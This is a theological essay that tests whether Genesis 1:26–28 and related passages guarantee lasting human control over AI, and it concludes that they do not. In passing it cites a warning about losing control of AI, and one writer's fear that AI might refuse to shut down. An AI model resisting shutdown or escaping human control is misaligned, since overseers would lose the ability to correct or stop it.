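# Whether the Genesis dominion mandate guarantees human control over AI

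## The argument and the passages it rests on

In the first chapter of the Bible, God makes human beings and tells them to fill the earth, subdue it and rule its creatures (Genesis 1:26–28). Christians call these words the dominion mandate, and sometimes the creation mandate or cultural mandate. Some Christians find reassurance about artificial intelligence in the mandate, reasoning that machines cannot end up in charge of humans because God put humans in charge of the earth.

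Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. God gave humans dominion over the earth.
2. What God gives cannot fail.
3. AI falls within what God gave.
4. Dominion includes effective control, that is, the actual ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

It follows that humans will keep control of AI. The argument is valid if "dominion" means the same thing throughout, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the word changes meaning. The argument also needs all four premises. For instance, someone who denied only the third could believe that humans will rule the fish and the cattle forever but still expect humans to lose control of AI. The following sections test each premise.

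The numbered argument is a reconstruction, but its parts are easy to find in Christian writing on AI. Joanna Ng, a former head of research at IBM Canada, supplies the third premise in Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (2020). She takes the mandate to cover the earth "and everything within it (Gen. 1:28), including AI". She uses this to criticize the goal of building a machine that would supersede humans, which is different from claiming that nobody could build one. In *Stewarding the Machine*, an article on Christian leadership, Barresi (2026) starts from the same verses and comes close to the fourth premise by writing that "humans retain ultimate control over the systems they design and deploy".

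Other writers draw different conclusions from the mandate. The New Testament scholar Michael Bird suggests in *AI and the Creation Mandate* that AI may itself partly fulfil it. Gaudet and Ogden, in *Thinking Biblically About Artificial Intelligence*, hold that it gives humans authority to develop AI, but only a "derivative" authority for which they answer to God, and that AI "must be a servant and not a master". The much gloomier *AI and the Cultural Mandate* (RealClearBooks, 2026) argues that humans have been abdicating their dominion ever since the Fall, the first disobedience in Genesis 3, and that AI may be a further step in the same direction.

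### What God says in Genesis

God is the only speaker in Genesis 1:26–28, and he speaks twice.

God first speaks about humans in Genesis 1:26, before they exist. He says, "Let us make humankind in our image", and lists what they are to rule: the fish, the birds, the cattle, "all the earth" and the creatures that move on it. The "us" has long puzzled readers. Biblia's *Genesis 1:26–28* includes notes from the NET Bible, a modern English version whose translators think God is most naturally addressing his heavenly court of angels. Many Christian theologians have preferred to see a hint of the Trinity.

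In verse 27 God makes humankind, male and female, in his image. In verse 28 he blesses them and tells them to be fruitful, multiply, fill the earth, subdue it, and rule the fish, the birds and every creature that moves on the ground. Cattle are listed separately in verse 26 but not in verse 28. Both lists consist of animals and the earth.

Being made in the "image of God" sets humans apart in these verses, but theologians disagree about what it means. Herzfeld, in *Theology and Technology*, sorts the answers into three kinds: a capacity such as reason, a relationship with God and other people, or the exercise of dominion itself. Middleton (2014) defends a version of the third, a "royal" reading in which the image is an office of rule, and claims that there is a near consensus for it among Old Testament scholars. Herzfeld quotes the German scholar Gerhard von Rad, who compares the image to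 the statues ancient kings put up in provinces where they did not appear in person, to mark their claim to rule there. On von Rad's account, God placed humans on earth in much the same way.

### A wish, a blessing and five imperatives

A good deal hangs on the grammar, because a promise, an order and a permission are different things to have received.

BethEden Hebrew Grammar's *Verb Imperative* explains that Hebrew imperatives exist only in the second person. God therefore cannot use one in verse 26, where he is talking about humans and not to them. The Lexham English Bible, in Biblia's *Genesis 1:26–31*, has "let them rule". The NET translators prefer "so they may rule", because after "let us make" a verb of this form normally expresses purpose or result. In the first rendering God decrees that humans should rule, and in the second ruling is the purpose of the image, but neither says that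 humans will rule.

Verse 28 opens with a blessing and continues with five imperatives. In verse 22, God has already blessed the fish and the birds in some of the same words, telling them to be fruitful and multiply. Fish and birds can't obey or disobey such an instruction, which is one reason to read the words as a gift of fertility more than as an order. But God tells only humans to "subdue" and "rule." The NET translators treat the five imperatives as two commands, to reproduce and to rule, and add that the blessing gives humans the ability to do both.

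*Gesenius' Hebrew Grammar*, the standard reference grammar, goes further. It separates imperatives that express real commands, such as God's order to Abram to leave his country, from those that express "a distinct assurance" or promise. It describes the second use as especially common where the person addressed has no power to bring the thing about, and lists Genesis 1:28 as an example. This is the best grammatical support for the reassuring argument, but the entry gives only the verse number, without specifying which of the five imperatives is meant. Having children fits the description of something outside human power much better than governing livestock does. The BethEden grammar lists instructions, permissions and assurances among the possible senses of a Hebrew imperative and leaves the choice to context. Hebrew grammar therefore allows verse 28 to be read as a promise but does not require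 it.

### Radah and kabash

The verb for "rule" in both verses is *radah*. Moen (2021), in *Active Directive*, quotes the translator Robert Alter's note that *radah* is not the usual Hebrew verb for ruling and in most places seems to suggest "an absolute or even fierce exercise of mastery". But CASE's *To 'rule over' and 'subdue' the creation* argues that the verb is not despotic in itself, and that biblical writers who mean despotic rule add a second word, *perek*, "harshness". The two views can be reconciled, because a verb can appear mostly in harsh settings without meaning harshness. If *radah* already carried that meaning, adding *perek* would add little.

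Bible Odyssey's *The Meaning of Dominion* proposes a softer reading, translating the phrase as "exercise skilled mastery among" the fish and birds. Its reasoning is partly ecological and partly grammatical. The grammatical argument is that the Hebrew preposition *b-*, which follows the verb, usually does not mean "over". This looks weak because Hebrew writers regularly use the same preposition after *mashal*, the more ordinary verb for ruling, to mark whoever is being ruled. Joseph's brothers use it this way in Genesis 37:8 when they ask whether he means to rule over them.

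Many commentators hear royal language in *radah*. CEFAW's annotated reading list, *Genesis 1.28 ‘subdue’ and ‘dominion’*, collects several of them. Claus Westermann traces the word to the royal court and notes that here it applies to human beings generally. Walter Brueggemann pictures a shepherd king who tends and feeds his animals. Sefaria's *Genesis and Human Stewardship of the Earth* cites an old rabbinic pun on the verb from the collection *Genesis Rabbah*. The Hebrew form for "let them rule" can also suggest going down, and in the pun a worthy man rules the beasts, while an unworthy one sinks below them and they rule him.

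*Kabash*, "subdue", is the harsher word, and its object is the earth. *A Handbook on Genesis* (Reyburn and Fry, 1997) gives its root sense as treading or trampling. Elsewhere in the Bible the verb describes conquering a country, enslaving people and, in the book of Esther, sexual assault. The NET translators find none of these senses suitable, because humans in Genesis 1 are not in conflict with the world, and instead choose the sense of bringing something under control for one's own advantage. They give examples an Israelite farmer might have thought of: cultivating fields, mining, felling trees for building and taming animals. The handbook also rules out a call to war and suggests "take control, be in charge". Norbert Lohfink, on the CEFAW list, proposes the still milder "take possession of".

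Most of this dispute is about how gently humans should rule. None of these scholars takes either verb to mean holding a title without power. This somewhat supports the fourth premise, although a word for real power can appear in a command as easily as in a guarantee.

### Psalm 8

The Psalms are Israel's prayers and songs, and the heading of Psalm 8 names King David as the author. This time a human being speaks, and he speaks to God from the first line to the last. He looks up at the night sky, feels small, and in verse 4 asks why God should pay humans any attention. Verses 5 to 8 give his answer. God has made them only a little less than the heavenly beings, has crowned them with honour, and has them rule what he made. "You have put all things under his feet", he continues, where "his" refers to the human race. Then comes the list: sheep and cattle, wild animals, birds, fish, and whatever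 else travels the paths of the sea. (Hebrew Bibles count the heading as verse 1, so there the numbers run one higher.)

The psalm resembles Genesis so closely that Bruce Waltke, quoted in Psalms: Layer by Layer's *Psalm 8 Verse by Verse*, calls it "Genesis 1:26-28 set to music". The image of the feet comes from conquest, as in the book of Joshua, where the Israelite commanders put their feet on the necks of five defeated kings. Psalms: Layer by Layer says that "all things" includes every creature, but it treats the list of animals as spelling out what the phrase means. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Psalm 8:6* similarly says that the poet is thinking primarily of animals.

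Psalm 8 is most useful to the argument about AI for its verb tense, which presents human dominion as a settled fact more clearly than Genesis does. God tells humans to rule in Genesis, but the psalm's "you have put" is a Hebrew perfect, the form for a completed act. The NET translators, in Biblia's *Psalm 8:4–6*, take it to describe the continuing effects of God's original mandate.

The tense of the verbs just before it, "you crowned him" and "you caused him to rule", is less settled. Psalms: Layer by Layer's *Psalm 8/Verbs* sets out the options. The Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, puts both verbs in the past. The commentator Peter Craigie thinks a future is quite possible, and the NET translators read the verbs as describing what God characteristically does.

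It is also unclear what God does in the second of these verbs. The English Standard Version, as quoted on Bible Hub, has "You have given him dominion", which sounds just like the first premise. The Hebrew is more literally "you cause him to rule", and the NET translators gloss "cause" as "permit, allow". If God causes humans to rule, they do rule, but if he only permits it, they might not.

The New Testament letter to the Hebrews quotes this part of the psalm and then adds, in one version in Open Bible Data's collection, "At present we do not yet see all things under his control". SIL's notes for Bible translators explain "under his feet" there as authority to rule, which God gave to "the Messiah and/or mankind".

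### Three things "control" can mean

"Control" in the conclusion of the argument could refer to any of three things.

Dominion could be a right to rule, meaning the authority or office that the passages give to humans, whether or not they exercise it. Psalms: Layer by Layer reads the crown in Psalm 8 as a symbol of this right. Von Rad's statues also fit this reading, because a king's statue in a distant province marks his claim to rule there, whether or not the province obeys him.

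It could be effective control, the practical ability named in the fourth premise, which is what most people outside the churches have in mind when they worry about AI. In *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for a British Christian charity, Wells quotes the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation: "We risk losing control over AIs as they become more capable."

Or it could be the final outcome of history. Wells offers this kind of reassurance when he writes that the end of the world is "in the hands of Jesus Christ alone", so Christians need not fear that a machine will bring it about. He also wants people to put guardrails into AI systems, so he evidently does not think that a secure ending guarantees that everything before it will go well.

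Haakon VII of Norway was the lawful king throughout the Second World War, but for most of it he had very little effective control of his country. In June 1940 he escaped to London from the invading German army. He refused to abdicate, but for the next five years the police in Oslo answered to the occupiers. He came home in June 1945. Anyone who had predicted in 1941 that he would return would have been correct, but the prediction would not have made the police obey him any sooner.

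The fourth premise is that having the right to rule means having effective control. Barresi's sentence about humans retaining "ultimate control" could refer to either one. It comes in a passage on accountability, where it explains why leaders may not blame an algorithm for a bad outcome, and a right to rule might be enough for that purpose. If the sentence refers to effective control, it is a claim about what people can actually make their machines do.

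## The case that dominion is a promise

The argument's second premise is that what God gives cannot fail. Anyone who applies this premise to dominion treats God's words in Genesis as a promise that human rule over the earth will last, or at least succeed in the end. Few writers defend this "promise reading" at length with AI in mind, but there is a serious case for it, most of which long predates computers.

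### The blessing in Genesis 1:28

Kevin Bauder, a theologian at Central Seminary, a Baptist school in Minnesota, denies that there is a cultural mandate. He reads the imperatives in Genesis 1:28 as a blessing rather than as orders, like "Live long and prosper" or a shop assistant telling a customer to have a nice day. The verse opens with "God blessed them", and God has already spoken some of the same words to the fish and the birds. Bauder concludes that God is describing capacities he has given to humans. They have filled the earth and subdued it, though imperfectly, he writes, and "even their sin has not been able to drive out these innate capacities".

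A blessing is a better foundation for a promise than a command would be, because the ability it gives doesn't depend on people's obedience. Brian Collins (2018), in *Genesis 1:26-28: Significance and Challenges*, finds support for this in Genesis 4, where the family of Cain, who had murdered his brother, produces the first city, musical instruments and metal tools. Collins takes this as a sign that the blessing remained in force even among wicked people, although he adds that sin has disordered the way humans rule.

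A defender of the promise reading can then cite Isaiah 55:11, where God says that his word will accomplish what he sends it to do, just as rain and snow water the ground. The first chapter of Genesis seems to give a series of examples, as when God says "Let there be light" and there is light. If he blesses humans with rule in the same way, they are certain to rule.

Isaiah says that God's word achieves "what he sends it to do", so readers need to know God's purpose in granting dominion before they can tell what the verse guarantees. God might have meant to guarantee human rule, or he might have meant to give humans an ability and leave its use to them. Isaiah can't mean that people always do what God tells them, because in Genesis 2 God tells Adam not to eat from a certain tree, and in Genesis 3 Adam eats from it.

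Reading the verse purely as a blessing avoids that problem, but the argument then depends on what a blessing confers. The NET translators take it to be an ability, and in their notes on Biblia they compare Genesis 17:16, where God's blessing enables the elderly Sarai to have a child. People can have an ability without using it, and they can meet something stronger than they are. Bauder, who is arguing about whether Christians have a duty to build culture, does not claim that the capacity for dominion makes losing dominion impossible.

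The blessing of the fish and birds in Genesis 1:22, "Be fruitful and multiply," is a useful test because we know what has happened to them since. It evidently did not guarantee that any particular kind of bird would survive. In the early nineteenth century the passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America. Hunters shot and netted the flocks by the million, and the last known pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914. The great auk and the dodo were already extinct by then.

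One could fairly reply that God blessed birds in general, and there are still plenty of birds. Humans are a single species, so the matching guarantee would be that some humans will always be around to have children. That would matter a good deal because it would count against AI wiping everyone out, but it would not settle who is in charge. Chickens show that a species can be fruitful under another's control, since they are the most numerous birds, with more than twenty billion alive at any time, and most of them spend their lives in sheds that humans own.

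Only humans receive the words "subdue" and "rule", so the comparison with birds cannot show that this part of the blessing will fail. But those words are also the ones that most resemble an instruction. Commentators who look for the blessing's fulfilment tend to find it in the births. The note on Genesis 1:28 in Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* cites the genealogies later in Genesis as evidence that God kept his word. On dominion, it says that fallen humans distort it into "self-deification and abuse of the creation".

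### "You have put all things under his feet"

Psalm 8 seems to settle whether humans will keep dominion by describing it as already given. David, writing long after Adam's disobedience, tells God, "You have put all things under his feet." In *Postmillennial Expectations in Creation Foundations* (2021), the American theologian Kenneth Gentry cites these lines, along with God's words to Noah in Genesis 9, as evidence that God never withdrew the mandate. Someone worried about AI might go further and argue that if all things are already under human feet, AI is too, so humans cannot lose control of it.

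But if David's past tense meant that humans already had effective control of every creature, he was wrong when he wrote it. Nobody in ancient Israel controlled the fish of the deep sea, and lions went on killing people there for centuries (e.g. 2 Kings 17:25). In Job 41, God asks Job whether he can pull in the sea monster Leviathan with a hook or keep it as a servant, and the expected answer is no. So what God had given humans by David's time was compatible with many animals remaining outside their control, as a right to rule would be.

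The genre of Psalm 8 also matters, because a statement in a hymn can be true and heartfelt without being a forecast. The psalm begins and ends with the same line praising God's name, and its lines about dominion express David's amazement that God notices humans at all.

Another biblical writer used almost the same question very differently. Job has lost his children, his property and his health. In Job 7:17–18 he asks God what human beings are, that God should make so much of them, visit them every morning and test them every moment. In the next verse he begs God to look away long enough for him to swallow his spit. Many commentators think Job is parodying the psalm. Later he complains that God has stripped him of his glory and taken the crown from his head (Job 19:9), which sounds like an answer to David's line about God crowning humans with glory and honour.

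Job, sitting among the ashes, turns the language of Psalm 8 against God, so it would be strange to read the psalm as a guarantee that humans will never be helpless. His complaint doesn't refute the psalm, since he is one man in misery and God rebukes him before the end of the book.

### Gifts that God does not take back

The apostle Paul seems to supply a general rule in Romans 11:29, where he writes that "the gifts and the calling of God are irrevocable." The King James Version has "without repentance", which is closer to the Greek word *ametamelēta*, meaning things one does not regret. If dominion is a gift from God, the reasoning goes, God will not take it back.

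In Romans 9 to 11, Paul asks whether God has rejected Israel because most Jews of his day had not accepted Jesus as the Messiah. He says no, and this sentence is part of his reason. The gifts are presumably the ones he lists in Romans 9:4–5, which include the covenants, the law and the promises, but not dominion over the earth. But he phrases his reason in general terms, so applying it more widely is not absurd.

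Even then, the rule would establish only that God won't cancel the gift. Humans might still lose the use of it, as Paul's own example suggests. A few verses earlier, he compares Israel to an olive tree. God has broken off some of the branches and can graft them back in (11:17–24). The gift still stands while those branches are off, but many of the people it belongs to get no benefit from it. Similarly, humans could keep the right to rule but lose effective control, roughly as King Haakon did while he lived in London.

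### Success within history

Postmillennialists expect much more than this. They believe that the gospel will transform the world before Christ returns. (The name means that he returns after the millennium, the thousand years in Revelation 20.) The publisher's description of Gentry's *He Shall Have Dominion* refers to a long period of "righteousness, peace, and prosperity" in a world that runs on biblical principles. Not all postmillennialists give Genesis 1:28 a large part in this, but those who do mostly follow R. J. Rushdoony, the author of *The Institutes of Biblical Law* (1973), and his son-in-law Gary North, whose commentary on Genesis is titled *The Dominion Covenant* (1982).

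Gentry draws on both men in *Creation, Eden, and Postmillennialism* (2021) to argue, roughly, that God made a covenant with creation in which he appointed humans as his deputies. In his account, the image of God equips them to rule, "let them rule" authorizes it, and the imperative "Rule" obliges them to do it. Two people could not manage the whole earth, so God also told them to multiply, and a multitude of people working together amounts to a culture. North adds that people must exercise dominion because it is part of their nature.

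Rushdoony says the Fall perverted the human urge for dominion into a desire to be God. But God responded with a promise. In Genesis 3:15 he tells the serpent that the woman's offspring will crush its head, which Christians have traditionally read as the first announcement of Christ's victory over Satan. Gentry stresses that Adam fell and Christ died within history, so he expects the results of Christ's victory to unfold within history too.

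The last step in the argument is the Great Commission, Jesus's instruction to make disciples of all nations (Matthew 28:18–20). In *Cultural Mandate & Great Commission (2)*, Gentry (2022) says that both the dominion mandate and the Great Commission support the postmillennial hope. He reasons that only believers can carry out the dominion mandate properly, and the Great Commission produces believers.

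The argument depends mostly on the step from Genesis 3:15 to victory within history, which does not come from Genesis 1. A Christian can agree that Christ has defeated Satan and still expect the full effects only when Christ returns. Gentry himself is fairly careful about this. When a reader doubted that Genesis 1 had anything to do with postmillennialism, he argued that the passage is powerfully relevant, but he concluded that the mandate "comports beautifully" with the postmillennial programme, which is a weaker claim than that it guarantees the programme's success.

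Other readers object to an earlier step in the argument. A commenter on Gentry's first article about the two mandates cites the Old Testament scholar Meredith Kline's point that God does not repeat the word "subdue" after the Fall. Robert Bowman went further in 1988, writing that the Bible never commands Christians to take dominion. American Vision's *Culture Is Downstream* quotes Bowman and disagrees with him.

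*The Earth Is the Lord's*, from Rushdoony's own foundation, Chalcedon, says that God has granted dominion, yet "man must actively take dominion" by working and by having many children. These claims are compatible, because God could guarantee an outcome and bring it about through human work. But they do mean that the confident school relies on more than the bare words of the grant.

If postmillennialism is true, machines could not exterminate humanity or rule it permanently before the long Christian age arrives. But postmillennialists set no date for that age, and most of them allow for severe setbacks before then. Humans could therefore lose control of AI systems for a century and later recover it without contradicting anything Gentry has written.

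Douglas Wilson, a pastor in Idaho, is one of the best-known postmillennialists in the United States, and his forecast for AI is bleak. In *AI-dolatry*, he predicts that something people call the singularity (the point at which AI improves itself beyond human reach) will arrive, and that it will be "a lying spirit". He pictures a world twenty years later in which the only sane people left are some fundamentalists in the hills of Arkansas. Practical Apologetics' *When AI Enters the Sanctuary* discussed the essay in March 2026 as a warning of catastrophe for the whole church.

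Wilson worries mainly that people will worship AI, though he thinks it has many lawful uses. In a follow-up, *Suspicious Adapters*, he also lists four practical threats. The first is that AI might refuse to shut down. "Where is the breaker we could throw?" he asks. Another is that a tyrant might use AI to switch off the cars and stoves of a rebellious region. He does not appeal to the dominion mandate in either essay to show that such things cannot happen.

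Jonathan Barlow is more optimistic. His essay *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* (2026) comes from the Theopolis Institute, a think tank whose president, Peter Leithart, is a postmillennialist, though Barlow does not call himself one. Barlow regards AI as a gift from God to help humans fill and subdue the earth. He also writes that "Humans will always rule over creation and other humans using technology", which taken alone is close to the conclusion of the reassuring argument. But he goes on to ask, in the same sentence, whether they will rule justly or cruelly, so his subject is the character of the rulers. He also warns that people tend to hand over judgment and conscience to AI "until we become an atrophied node of our own artifact", which seems hard to reconcile with humans staying in control.

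### Can a made thing surpass its maker?

Another argument for reassurance, which doesn't rely on the mandate, is that humans made AI and nothing can become greater than its maker. The conclusion would then follow even if Genesis 1:28 were only an instruction.

*Is artificial intelligence (AI) biblically possible?*, an article on Got Questions, a popular website that answers Bible questions, gives a mathematical version of this case. It cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as strong evidence that nothing can end up "more complex or more capable than its originator". It also argues that to build an AI better than a human brain, people would have to understand themselves fully and then surpass themselves, and that this is a contradiction.

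In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. The theorem applies to any such system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), has axioms a computer could list, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and from that derive the opposite of G, which would make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is a true sentence of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

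The theorem has nothing to do with makers and the things they make, and if anything it supports the opposite conclusion. Adding G, the unprovable sentence, to the axioms gives a new system that proves everything the old one did and G as well. A short computer program can do this, so even a simple machine can write down a system stronger than the one it began with. The new system is stronger even though it will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

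The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, made a more careful argument. They argued that a human mathematician can see that a formal system's Gödel sentence, G, is true although the system cannot prove it, so the human mind must be more than a machine. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows G is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and for a very complicated system she may have no way of knowing this. Even if the argument succeeded, it would at most show that people can do something machines cannot, which would not by itself make people safe from machines.

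The second half of the Got Questions argument, that we must first understand ourselves, fails because engineers can build things that do what the engineers cannot do or fully explain. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program. Modern AI systems likewise acquire most of their abilities through training rather than explicit programming.

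Wilson starts from much the same maxim as Got Questions but reaches a different conclusion. He writes in *AI-dolatry* that water does not rise above its own level, so whatever humans create will bear their imprint. He applies this to goodness. In his view humans are sinners, so he expects their creation to be as bad as they are and very powerful. This version of the maxim is more plausible but much less reassuring.

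An essay for The Gospel Coalition, adapted from the book *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), gives Christians a further reason to be wary of arguments about what machines will never do. In the nineteenth century, some theologians looked for God in the gaps in scientific knowledge, and those gaps kept shrinking. The essay warns against a similar "humanity of the gaps", which defines being human by whatever AI has not yet mastered and so makes the definition depend on what machines can do. People said that AI would never be creative or beat the best humans at the board game Go, and then it did both.

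Barlow thinks the mistake is measuring humans and machines on the same scale. He describes an intern who raced a humanoid robot at sorting packages for ten hours in May 2026 and won by 192 packages out of nearly 13,000. If human dignity depended on winning such contests, it would soon be lost. Barlow bases it instead on the image of God and on Christ, where no machine can threaten it. That seems wise as theology, but it also means that people could keep their dignity while machines outperformed them at everything that gives one party control over another.

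### How often anyone makes the claim outright

Christians sometimes say that machines will not take over, but few appear to claim explicitly, at least in print, that the dominion mandate rules it out. The claim may be more common in sermons and conversation, since an inference like this is easier to make in passing than to defend in writing. The writers who come closest to making it usually argue on other grounds.

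Patheos' *Does God Place Limits on Artificial Intelligence?* asserts most bluntly that AI "will never overcome its creator", because humans created AI and God could turn off whatever powers it. It also draws reassurance from a speech by King Benjamin in the Book of Mormon. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research project that collected predictions about AI in 2023, argues that an all-powerful and good creator made humans for a purpose, and that nobody can build a machine strong enough to undo that purpose. The contributor denies outright that AI could wipe out humanity, but relies on God's purpose in general and never mentions dominion. The same contributor thinks that misused AI could throw the world into a new Dark Age.

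*Image and Artifact*, a confessional statement on AI, has separate articles on dominion and on machines and history. It cites Genesis 1:28 to show that inventing tools is lawful. When it denies "that men are the mere subjects of the machines they have made", it appeals to God's government of history, and its authors say elsewhere that they are not predicting what engineers will achieve. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* also relies on God's sovereignty and acknowledges that great harm may lie ahead.

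Writers who apply the mandate directly to AI often sound worried. In *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, the newsletter author pastormiles judges AI by Psalm 8 and fears that what fallen humans create tends towards subjugation. *Toward a Language of Creation*, in Christian Scholar's Review, calls for universities to teach "a proper sense of dominion" so that people will master the new tool "and not become enslaved to it".

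## The case that dominion is a task people can fail at

Warnings like these make sense if dominion is a job that people can do badly or neglect. On this "task reading" of Genesis 1:28, "subdue" and "rule" are commands, and people often disobey God's commands. Those who hold this reading accept the first premise of the reassuring argument, that God gave humans dominion, but they think he gave it roughly as an employer gives someone a job. The second premise, that what God gives cannot fail, then looks much less plausible, because people often fail at their jobs.

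In *The Command to Rule over the Creation*, Twardziłowski (2020) reads verse 26 as God's intention and verse 28 as an order. The promise reading relies mainly on the blessing before the order, but that blessing easily fits Twardziłowski's reading if, as the NET translators think, it gives people the ability to carry out the order.

### Tilling and keeping

Readers who see dominion as a task usually explain the order by the next chapter, where God puts the man in the garden of Eden "to till it and keep it" (Genesis 2:15). Michael Stead, who wrote the CASE article on the two Hebrew verbs, says the best way to learn what "subdue" means is to look at how humans did it, and Adam starts by gardening. Eden needs this work even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Stead also cites Exodus 23:29, where God explains why he will drive the inhabitants out of Canaan gradually. If they all left within a year,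 the land would have too few people, so the fields would go to waste and wild animals would overrun the country.

Phillips (2011), in *A Creature among Creatures or Lord of Creation*, argues that most of the earth cannot have been a garden, because Eden has an entrance and rivers flow out of it into other countries. Phillips concludes that God wanted humans to extend the garden until the whole earth had Eden's order and productivity, so on this account dominion was unfinished when God gave it.

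The Hebrew verb for "keep", *shamar*, also means "guard". In Genesis 3 the serpent persuades Eve to disobey God, Adam joins her, and God expels them both. Adam loses his post, and God stations cherubim, a kind of heavenly creature, to "guard" (again *shamar*) the way to the tree of life (3:24).

Hiebert (1996), in *Rethinking Dominion Theology*, follows the many scholars who regard Genesis 1 and Genesis 2 as separate creation stories with different ideas about humans. In Genesis 2 God makes the first human out of topsoil, as he does the plants and animals, and the word usually translated "till" is *avad*, the ordinary Hebrew verb for serving a master. If Hiebert is right, Genesis 2:15 can't define "subdue" in Genesis 1, though it would still describe a task, and a humbler one.

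### Is stewardship too gentle?

The most popular form of the task reading is stewardship, the idea that humans manage the earth for God, who still owns it. Stead begins his case for it with Psalm 8, which echoes Genesis 1 but uses the more common verb *mashal* in place of *radah*. Other biblical writers use *mashal* and related words for God's own rule over what he has made, and in Psalm 145 that rule largely consists of feeding living things. Stead infers that humans should rule in the same spirit. He adds that God gives humans separate permission to eat plants (Genesis 1:29) and later meat (9:3), which they would not have needed if ruling meant doing as they liked.

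Stewards can lose their positions. In one of Jesus's parables, a rich man hears that his steward is wasting his property and dismisses him (Luke 16:1–2). If humans hold the earth on similar terms, they can fail as stewards too.

Some critics think the verbs are too violent to support this reading. The University of Exeter's guide to the debate cites the biblical scholar Norman Habel, who thinks they mean harsh domination and control. Stead's method is also open to question, because he looks only at passages where *mashal* describes rule over creation, while admitting in a footnote that it describes domination elsewhere in Genesis. J. W. Rogerson, whose work is on the CEFAW reading list, thinks that if anything softens the two verbs, it is the wider story in Genesis 1–9.

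Hiebert grants that stewardship is closer to Genesis than exploitation is, but calls it "too simple". He says that when biblical writers use *radah* of an Israelite king, they always mean his rule over enemies, and that they usually use a different verb for his rule over his own people. Hiebert thinks Genesis 1 uses the verb for ruling enemies because Israelites farmed rocky hillsides with unreliable rain and no machinery, so nature must have seemed like an opponent, and usually the stronger one. He concludes that the language of dominion comes from "a context of human powerlessness".

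The command to subdue the earth is awkward for the gentler kind of stewardship, but it is a bigger problem for reading dominion as a promise. It implies that the earth does not already submit, and attempts to subdue an opponent sometimes fail. Twardziłowski notes that *kabash* ("subdue") assumes a stronger party and a weaker one. The command presumably assumes that humans can be the stronger party, but it does not follow that they always will be.

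Christian Ethics Today's *Rethinking Dominion in Genesis 1:27-28* argues that *kabash* has a place within stewardship because caretakers with no practical authority over what they look after are unlikely to look after it well. This supports part of the fourth premise, since it implies that good stewardship requires effective control. A Christian who agrees has a reason to keep AI systems under control and would have to count losing control of them as bad stewardship, but people are sometimes bad stewards.

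The University of Exeter guide expresses doubt that anyone can settle objectively whether Genesis 1 favours exploitation or responsible care. Whether the mandate guarantees human control over AI does not depend on the answer, because people can fail at either.

### What God told Cain

In Genesis 4, God speaks to Cain about ruling over sin, and in the next verse Cain kills his brother Abel. Cain, a farmer, and Abel, a shepherd, are the sons of Adam and Eve. Both bring offerings to God, who prefers Abel's, and Cain is furious. God warns him that sin is crouching at his door and wants to have him, then adds three Hebrew words about ruling over it, *ve'atta timshol bo*.

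The King James Version translates God's words to Cain about sin in Genesis 4:7 as "and thou shalt rule over him". The version in CCEL's *Gen 4* has "but you must rule over it", and a Jewish translation has "Yet you can be its master". The verb, *timshol*, is a Hebrew imperfect, which can express a future event, an obligation or a possibility. The NET translators, in their notes on Biblia, choose obligation but list "you can have mastery over it" as another option.

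John Steinbeck built his novel *East of Eden* around this word. His character Lee explains that "thou shalt" is a promise, that the American Standard Version's "do thou" is an order, and that the Hebrew really means "thou mayest", which leaves the choice to us. Jewish Review of Books' *The Most Important Word in the World* points out that Steinbeck misspelled the word as "timshel" and that it cannot mean simply "thou mayest", because most of it is the verb "rule". Lee also oversimplifies the English, since "thou shalt" can be a command, as it is in the King James Version's Ten Commandments.

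Still, Lee's three options are the right ones to test. If God is making a promise, it fails in the very next verse, when Cain kills Abel. The Protestant reformer John Calvin made this point in *Institutes Of The Christian Religion*, against people who quoted the verse to prove that humans can overcome sin by their own efforts. If God's words are a promise, he asked, where is the fulfilment? He expected his opponents to reply that the promise had an unspoken condition, so that Cain would win if he fought, and he dismissed this as a subterfuge. That seems a little unfair, since God has just used the word "if" twice. But a conditional promise would do little for the reassuring argument, because plenty of atheists could agree that humans will keep control of AI if they make the necessary effort.

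If God is instead giving an order, Cain breaks it. Calvin thought that if the verse is about sin at all, it must be an order, "declaring not what we are able, but what it is our duty to do". He denies that an order shows that people are able to obey it, so on his view, reading dominion as a task doesn't guarantee that humans are able to rule. Many Christians would reply that God would not order people to do the impossible, but even they can allow that people lose abilities they once had. A sentry ordered to stay awake may do so easily at nine in the evening but find at four in the morning that he can't.

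The remaining option is that God is telling Cain what he may do. According to *God's Admonition to Cain*, from the Pardes Institute of Jewish Studies, most classical Jewish commentators prefer this reading because they want to protect Cain's free will. Ramban, a thirteenth-century rabbi, took God to mean that people can turn back from sin at any point, though Cain does not.

The pronouns are also puzzling, because the Hebrew word for "sin" is feminine here but God says "rule over *him*". The Pardes commentary suggests that Cain, who could think only of his brother, heard God telling him that he would prevail over Abel. This is a guess about Cain's thoughts, but if it is right, he mistook a warning for a guarantee.

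Other readers think God did mean Abel. The Septuagint, as translated in TIPs' *If you do well will you not be accepted (Genesis 4:7)*, has "he shall turn to you" and "you should rule over him". Calvin also preferred this interpretation. He took God to be reproaching Cain for resenting a younger brother who was already under his authority. In that case, Cain murdered someone he had a right to rule.

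*Timshol* is a form of *mashal*, the verb David uses in Psalm 8:6 for human rule over God's works. The verb alone doesn't show whether anyone's rule will last, because Genesis uses it both for the sun and moon, whose rule over the day and night has lasted (1:18), and for Cain, who immediately fails to rule over sin.

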